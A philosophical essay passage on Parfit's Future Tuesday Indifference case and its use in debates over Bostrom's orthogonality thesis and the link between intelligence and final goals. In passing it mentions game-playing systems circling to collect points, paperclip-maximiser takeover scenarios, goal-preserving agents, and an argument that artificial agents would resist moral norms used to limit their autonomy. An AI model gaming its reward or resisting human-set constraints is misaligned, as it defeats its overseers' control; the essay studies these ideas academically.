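Sharon Street defends a man of this kind in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference: Ideally Coherent Eccentrics and the Contingency of What Matters* (2009). An ideally coherent eccentric has very strange values that fit together perfectly and do not rest on any mistake about facts or logic. Street holds that what matters is contingent on the values a person starts from. On this view, an eccentric who disregards Tuesday's agony need not be overlooking anything. The obvious objection is that he seems plainly irrational. According to Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street replies that he no longer seems irrational once we imagine him in detail.

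Both philosophers think the changeable man is a poor test. Chappell observes that his earlier selves may be wronging the Tuesday self by making him suffer against his will. We might then mistake a moral objection for a judgement about rationality.

Street's own example is a constant character called Indy. A bizarre evolutionary history has given him a regular psychological cycle in which he periodically feels detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. These periods happen to coincide with Tuesdays. He is equally untroubled by Tuesday's pains before and after he has them. Since he stays calm, he may not really suffer on Tuesdays in the ordinary way, and booking a painful operation for one no longer seems foolish.

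Chappell replies that Indy may prefer to have pains when they will not make him suffer, as any sensible hedonist would, rather than caring about Tuesdays as such. His detachment from pain does not depend on knowing what day it is. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no other way to tell the day, he might notice at some point that he had stopped caring about his pain, and infer that it was Tuesday.

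To separate the two motives, Chappell offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, produced by an experience machine, a device that can create any experience. If he chooses Tuesday, the operators will prevent him from detaching himself from the pain, if necessary by brainwashing him into thinking that it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all and had merely never experienced any. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks, his apparent reasonableness was an illusion.

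This is a good objection to using Indy as evidence, because our sympathy for him did depend on the thought that he would not suffer. It is weaker against Street's wider view. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems, intuitively, as irrational as ever. Street could agree that it seems so to people with our values, and still deny that someone who chooses the intense suffering has made a mistake by the standards of his own values. Chappell's objection undermines Indy's role in making her view easier to believe, but it does not give a new argument that the view is false.

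A subjectivist may also be able to explain why the choice of Tuesday seems so bad. The man in the machine hates what he is feeling and wants it to stop. If Sobel is right that reasons we will have later can give us reasons now, this man has a reason to choose Wednesday, and it comes from his own later desire. (It is awkward that the desire seems to depend on a false belief about the date, since many subjectivists discount such desires.)

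Chappell could not easily leave out the deception. If the man knew that it was Tuesday and truly did not mind what he was feeling, we could doubt whether he was in agony. It is therefore unclear whether anyone without false beliefs could be in agony on a Tuesday and completely indifferent to it at the time.

### Treating like cases alike

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, avoids this difficulty with another example. Garfield feels pain in the same way every day but especially wants not to have it on Mondays. He would rather have a painful operation next Tuesday without anaesthetic than next Monday with it, and he is relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday and not a Monday. If he always gives Monday's pain twenty times the normal weight, his preference for ten units of pain on a Tuesday over one unit on a Monday will never reverse.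 Podgorski points out that Parfit's man distinguishes both between days of the week and between the future and the present or past, and that either distinction might be what makes him seem irrational. Garfield still seems irrational, although he distinguishes only between days of the week.

The natural complaint is that Garfield's preference is arbitrary. Podgorski, following the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, calls a difference arbitrary if it gives us no reason to prefer one thing to another. Sullivan regards avoiding arbitrary preferences as an elementary requirement of coherence. Podgorski disagrees, and he seems right. Preferences that run in a circle conflict with one another, but if someone prefers apples to oranges for no reason, his preferences don't conflict. Objecting to this preference means asking him to justify it, so the charge of arbitrariness is substantive rather than structural.

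A Humean defender of Garfield will say that no final preference needs a reason. A more moderate defender might say that a preference is permissible when there is no reason for or against it, just as an act is morally permissible when morality neither requires nor forbids it. The second reply works better for a choice between two equal pains than for a choice of ten units of pain over one, since Parfit thinks we have a strong reason against choosing the greater pain.

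Podgorski also considers the theory that a person's well-being consists in getting what he wants. If that is true, Garfield's preference makes pain on Tuesday better for him in one way than pain on Monday, and so gives him a reason to prefer pain on Tuesday. This looks circular, but he might start with the preference for no reason and later keep it because satisfying it is good for him.

Calling Garfield imprudent does not answer these replies. Rational people can care about things other than their own interests, such as creating beautiful art. A critic would have to explain why avoiding pain on Mondays could not be another such concern, and as Podgorski says, the criticism would then rest entirely on that explanation.

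Michael Smith has tried to explain how desires can be faulty without assuming that some things are worth wanting regardless of what we desire. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that we can criticise final desires that are not suitably general, or that do not belong to a maximally coherent and unified set. He modelled this on how we revise our moral principles, looking for more general ones that fit together better. The man who ignores future Tuesdays wants to avoid future pain on every other day and makes an unexplained exception for Tuesdays. His desires would be more general without the exception, and a subjectivist can say so without claiming that pain is bad. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith still thinks that some final desires can be criticised in this way, and that Parfit's objections show at most that not all of them can.

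But, as Chappell observed, the man could also make his concern uniform by ceasing to care about any future pain, which would only make him worse. He would then do nothing to reduce the pain of tomorrow's operation from ten units to one, whatever day tomorrow was. The demand for generality gives him no reason to start caring about Tuesdays instead. If his only fault were treating like cases differently, ceasing to care would cure it.

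A defender of coherence might say the cure is incomplete because the man still treats present and future pain differently. When the operation is due, he will pay to postpone it to the next day, and then he will pay again. But this objection cannot explain why he is worse than before. He could also resolve it, at least in principle, if he stopped minding present pain too, which would bring him no closer to caring about the future.

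### What an agent has to want

Smith has a stronger reply to Parfit, on which coherence involves more than uniformity. Smith argues that a rational person has two capacities, to form beliefs for reasons and to satisfy desires, and that each can interfere with the other. In wishful thinking, for example, our desires distort our beliefs. Smith suggests that the capacities fit together fully only in someone who also has final desires to keep both capacities and not to interfere with anyone's use of them, including their own, now or later. Agony is bound to undermine their use, and Smith suggests that this may be how it differs from mere pain. A fully coherent person would therefore want to avoid future agony as a means to keeping the capacities working.

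Parfit thought subjectivists could not claim that every fully rational person would want to avoid agony, because their theories concern how we deliberate and set almost no limits on what we may want afterwards. Smith replies that subjectivists can derive this desire from their theory's account of coherence, so they need not build it in.

By 2024 Smith had given this requirement a different basis. *The Moral Problem* had relied on the hope that all ideal reasoners would end up with the same final desires, which would then not be arbitrary. Smith now thinks the argument for this convergence fails. Two excellent philosophers, one a utilitarian and one not, might each make their views coherent and still disagree. We could not tell which had started from credible premises without already knowing what is desirable.

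Smith now begins instead with what it is to be an agent. Just as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts, we can rank agents by how reliably they do what they have most reason to do. An agent is less reliable if his present desires may lead him to thwart what he will later have reason to do. Smith concludes that the best agents have two strong final desires, and that anyone without them is open to criticism. The first is for everyone to have the capacities needed to satisfy desires and to learn how to satisfy them. The second is not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, including the agent's own later use, provided that this use does not interfere with anyone else's.

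This gives a plausible account of what is wrong with the changeable man, who thwarts his later self. On Sunday he arranges an operation that he will be desperate to escape on Tuesday, and he may even pay the clinic to hold him to it. A man who is indifferent to all future agony is ready to do the same to himself on any day, which would explain why he is worse.

The constant man is harder to criticise in this way, because his earlier self will not thwart any desire he has on Tuesday. Smith also now accepts that, beyond the two required desires, an ideal agent's final desires can be arbitrary, since it is up to each of us how we want to live. The constant man and Garfield could both appeal to this freedom, though they would still have to show that their desires are suitably general. A subjectivist might be happy to conclude that Parfit's man is irrational, while Street's may only be odd.

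But Smith acknowledges that Humeans cannot remain Humeans if they accept that the two desires are required. They would have to criticise someone for lacking particular final desires even if his desires are general, unified and coherent. Smith's view is therefore close to Parfit's 1984 claim that reason can require us to have certain final desires, although Smith bases the requirement on the nature of agency and not on what pain is like.

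An eccentric might also ask why he should care about being a good example of an agent. Smith had made a similar point against another theory, observing that a burglar's best next move might be to lie to the security guard, but that this gives nobody a reason to want to lie. Agency differs from burglary in that we can't give it up and go on making choices, but it doesn't obviously follow that we have a reason to be good agents.

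Smith's explanation of why we should avoid agony faces a further difficulty, because a general anaesthetic also stops a person from forming beliefs and pursuing desires. If that were all that was wrong with agony, an hour of unconsciousness would be about as bad as an hour of agony, and patients would have little reason to accept an anaesthetic. Smith could answer that someone in agony desperately wants it to stop, while someone who is unconscious wants nothing, so only the first has a desire that an earlier self might thwart. This is a better explanation, but like Sobel's it relies on the person's later desire for the agony to end. Parfit would reply that the person will have this desire because of what agony is like, and that what it is like already gives him a reason to care on Sunday.

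## What the case shows about intelligence, rationality and arbitrary goals

Suppose that Parfit is right, and the man who ignores future Tuesdays is irrational however well his attitudes fit together. It may seem to follow that nobody of great intelligence could share his indifference. Whether it does follow depends on which of these claims the case refutes:

1. The skill claim: any final desire is compatible with great skill at prediction and planning.
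2. The instrumental claim: any final desire is compatible with perfect instrumental rationality.
3. The full-rationality claim: any final desire is compatible with full rationality, which includes responding to the reasons there are.

A person can be highly skilled without being perfectly instrumentally rational, like a brilliant chess player who gambles away money he badly wants to save. If there are reasons of the kind Parfit believed in, full rationality requires more than skill or instrumental rationality. So someone can deny that full rationality is compatible with any final goal and still accept that skill and instrumental rationality are.

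If Parfit's argument succeeds, it refutes only the full-rationality claim. Parfit had to make his man well informed and good at choosing means, because otherwise a follower of Hume could blame the man's choice on ignorance or bad planning. The argument therefore depends on someone with a bizarre final desire who plans perfectly well, and such a person is possible according to the skill claim.

A man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays could plan well. Suppose a hedonist multiplies each day's expected pain by a weight, adds up the results and picks the plan with the lowest total. An ordinary hedonist gives every day a weight of one. The constant man, who never minds Tuesday's pain, differs only in giving Tuesdays a weight of zero. Better forecasts and a more thorough search through possible plans would help both of them. Parfit's own man is a less clear example of perfect instrumental rationality,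 because he may give something up to undo his earlier choices, but he could be just as skilled at forecasting and planning.

### Bostrom's use of the case

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom put forward in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is close to the skill claim. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, so that an artificial mind of more or less any intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

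Bostrom uses the Tuesday man to explain why he states the thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality. By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. Philosophers such as Parfit often mean more by "rationality". Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit is right to call the man irrational. The man could have "impeccable instrumental rationality", and therefore great intelligence, even if he lacks some sensitivity to objective reasons that a fully rational agent would have. Bostrom prefers the narrower concept because he wants to predict what different systems would do, and a system that falls short of our normative standards could still be very powerful.

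He makes a similar point about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts that necessarily motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent might predict and plan superbly while lacking some faculty needed for full comprehension. The thesis also does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate us without desires. Even if some beliefs can motivate us on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs.

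One could object that this makes the thesis true by definition, since skill at reaching goals does not tell us which goals to have. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws a similar distinction, using "wisdom" to mean judging whether a goal is worth pursuing. But a definition cannot show that a mind otherwise good at everything could have the first ability without the second. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes one way the two might be linked. Perhaps an agent could want paperclips for their own sake only if a defect in its ability to reflect kept it from noticing how pointless this is, and the same defect would limit its intelligence.

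Parfit's man seems to be a counterexample to any general connection of this kind. He has no false beliefs about his choice, so it is hard to say what defect in his thinking would spoil his other plans. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, lists what we would have to believe to deny that capable agents with a given goal could exist, for instance that no training could produce one, and that a society would fail to build one even with a million years and huge resources. In the Tuesday case, this would mean that nobody could ever set a competent pain-minimising planner's weight for pain on Tuesdays to zero.

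Existing machines also provide some evidence. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a rule that scores a system's behaviour, and the system learns to raise its score. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that developers can train systems to do very well under almost any such rule, even a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this collected points. Dung leaves open whether training under such varied rules could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems.

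### Would a more intelligent man care about Tuesdays?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses Parfit's case against Bostrom in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The blogger argues that a fully rational Tuesday man would recognise that the day of the week does not affect how bad a pain is, and would start to care about all days equally. Likewise, a mind vastly more intelligent than any human would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goals. The blogger does not consider this conclusive, and puts the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true at nearly 50%.

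The argument goes from what a fully rational man would want to what a very intelligent mind would want. To get there, it needs three premises:

1. Some things are worth wanting or avoiding, whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A sufficiently general intelligence would discover which things these are.
3. Discovering this would change what it wants.

Parfit's description of the man already raises a problem for this argument. The man recognises that the day does not affect how bad the pain is, but he still does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. To change, he would also have to learn that the pain gives him a reason to care about it now, and learning this would have to move him. One commenter on the post said that the man's problem is not a lack of intelligence, so it is circular to assume that enough intelligence would make him rational in Parfit's sense.

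### Are there such truths?

The premise that some things are worth wanting, regardless of what we actually want, is called objectivism about reasons. The Tuesday case supports it for readers who share Parfit's reaction. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards a related view, moral realism, which holds that there are objective moral truths.

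But even if Parfit is right about the case, it does not show that a machine that turned people into paperclips would be irrational. The Tuesday man ignores pain that he will hate, whereas the machine would ignore other people's interests, and Parfit doubted that it is irrational to care about nobody else. A machine that felt nothing would also have no future agony of its own to ignore. Bentham's Bulldog answers that a rational being would see the distinction between itself and others as arbitrary. That may be true, but it is a separate claim, which the blogger admits is controversial. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) observes that philosophers who think reason governs our choice of ends disagree widely about which ends it requires.

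### Would intelligence find them?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give the best case for thinking that a general intelligence would discover what is worth wanting. They argue that people can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do, so we should expect an intellect far superior to ours to be capable of the same. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a mind capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and that there are no married bachelors, and sees no reason why it would miss the truth about what to pursue.

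The later post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* presents this as a general tendency. Intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, and if moral realism is true, these will include true moral beliefs. A commenter replied that such tendencies might be weak and other factors might outweigh them, so we cannot conclude that a very intelligent agent is likely to be moral.

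Intelligence also makes us less likely to believe what is false. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives the example that the smarter one gets, the harder it is to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If Hume was right about final desires, a more intelligent Tuesday man would be less likely to believe that he has a reason to care about pain on future Tuesdays. The premise that intelligent agents find truths about such reasons therefore doesn't help persuade anyone who doubts that those truths exist.

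Those who believe in objective moral truths still have to explain how reflection would lead people to them from any starting point. One reply to Bentham's Bulldog compares our moral assumptions to Euclid's parallel postulate, which people took for granted until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. Another commenter compared beliefs to a giant web with many clusters, each coherent and easy to defend. On this view, reasoning takes us towards a nearby cluster, but nothing identifies the true one, so a thinker who starts in the wrong place may never reach it.

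Mathematics also differs from the Tuesday case in how people discover their mistakes. An engineer who gets calculus wrong may find that her bridges fall down. The constant man will never discover in this way that he is wrong about what to want, because by his own standards everything goes as planned. A realist could correctly reply that much of pure mathematics has no practical test either, but mathematicians have proofs, and nobody has produced a proof about final desires that would force Hubin to agree with Parfit.

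### Would finding them change what the agent wants?

Häggström notes that an intelligent agent might work out what is worth wanting and still not care. Moral truths would govern its behaviour only if they existed, could be known by any sufficiently intelligent agent, and motivated whoever knew them. Moral internalism, the claim that moral judgements necessarily motivate us, divides philosophers more evenly than realism does. In the survey that Dung cites, about 41% of the specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% accepted or leaned towards its denial.

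It is not clear that internalism would help. Many internalists think only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and Parfit's complaint about the Tuesday man is that he isn't rational. Dung therefore considers a stronger version, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Internalists of this kind accept that there could be amoralists, who write excellent ethics papers but feel no inclination to do what they recommend. They say that amoralists are not making genuine moral judgements, because their judgements do not motivate them. In the same way, if a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalists would only conclude that it had not really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting".

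It is hard to defend both the premise that intelligence discovers what is worth wanting and the premise that the discovery changes what we want. If discovering a reason means being able to state it and apply it correctly, intelligence may be enough, but the agent's desires may not change. We could instead count something as a discovery only when it moves the agent. The discovery would then always affect what the agent wants, but intelligence may not be enough for the discovery. Defenders of the Deliberative Theory faced the same choice over what to count as "thinking clearly".

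*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) treats a language model's grasp of ethics and human intentions, including in the paperclip scenario, as evidence against the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis allows an agent to understand ethics perfectly. If a model also behaves well, that shows only that intelligence can be combined with good goals, which Bostrom never denied.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that the Tuesday case shows we don't need a prior desire to be moved by a reason, since a fully rational man would not be indifferent. That may be right about a fully rational man, but the orthogonality thesis concerns intelligent agents, and the argument was supposed to show that such agents would be rational in this way.

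Defenders of the thesis also face a difficulty. Häggström argues that an agent considering a change to its final goal must judge the change by some criterion, which its existing goal will supply. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips. The constant man could reason similarly that if he came to care about Tuesdays, he would accept more pain on the days that matter to him now. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligent machine could not simply see that ecosystems are worthier than paperclips, Häggström answered that its goal would then have been something else all along, such as making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that a mind can keep a fixed final goal however intelligent it becomes, which a realist may deny.

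People sometimes seem to change their final desires after reflection. It is hard to tell whether the reasons they discover are enough on their own to change those desires, or whether the reasons appeal to something they already wanted. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post gave the example of a child who stops stealing after learning that it makes the victim suffer, whereas a psychopath who learned the same thing would carry on. The Tuesday man might give up his indifference if he also wanted all his desires to be reasonable, but Parfit does not say that he wants this.

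Knowing moral truths might not be enough to make an agent keep moral norms, even if those truths could motivate it. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) thinks that artificial agents might come to share our values by discovering the same moral truths, but she argues that they would not willingly keep moral norms that people were using to suppress their autonomy.

### What is possible and what is likely

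Bentham's Bulldog thinks the important question is whether a mind that became brilliant would in fact keep a goal like making paperclips, not whether we can imagine one that does. We can also imagine someone brilliant who rejects evolution, but we should expect a mind that reasons well in general to accept it. Bentham's Bulldog's question is reasonable, but it is different from Bostrom's, which is about what could exist in principle. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also interprets the orthogonality thesis modestly, as the claim that intelligence does not *guarantee* any particular final goal.

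Parfit stipulated that the man has this attitude, so the case is no evidence of how likely such attitudes are. There may be good reasons to expect them to be rare. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that minds which compete and keep improving themselves would tend to lose such narrow goals. One reason is that they would have to keep reinterpreting an old goal as their understanding of the world changed. The Tuesday man might have similar problems. If he took no care to avoid injury on Tuesdays, natural selection might eliminate people like him, and if he left Earth, he would have to decide what counted as a Tuesday. These problems would make his attitude a disadvantage, but they would not make it irrational. The paper predicts that minds will tend to pursue greater intelligence for its own sake,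 not that they will come to want what is worth wanting in Parfit's sense.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training texts. He thinks that an intelligence without such values could not tell which of countless possibilities were relevant. This argument may or may not rule out a mind that cares only about paperclips, but it does little to rule out the Tuesday man. He cares in the ordinary way about his pains and pleasures on six days of the week, so he has plenty of guidance about what is relevant.

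Intelligence can also lead an agent to change its goals even if it finds nothing wrong with them. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe agents that alter what they want so that others will trust them or make deals with them. They conclude that more or less any goal could go with any level of intelligence in *some* environment, but not in every environment. Suppose someone offered the Tuesday man relief from years of pain on other days if he took a pill that would make him care about pain on Tuesdays. If he were intelligent enough to see that this was a good bargain, he would take the pill. He would then have the concern that Parfit thought he should have had from the start, but he would have acquired it to avoid pain on other days, not because of what pain on a Tuesday is like.
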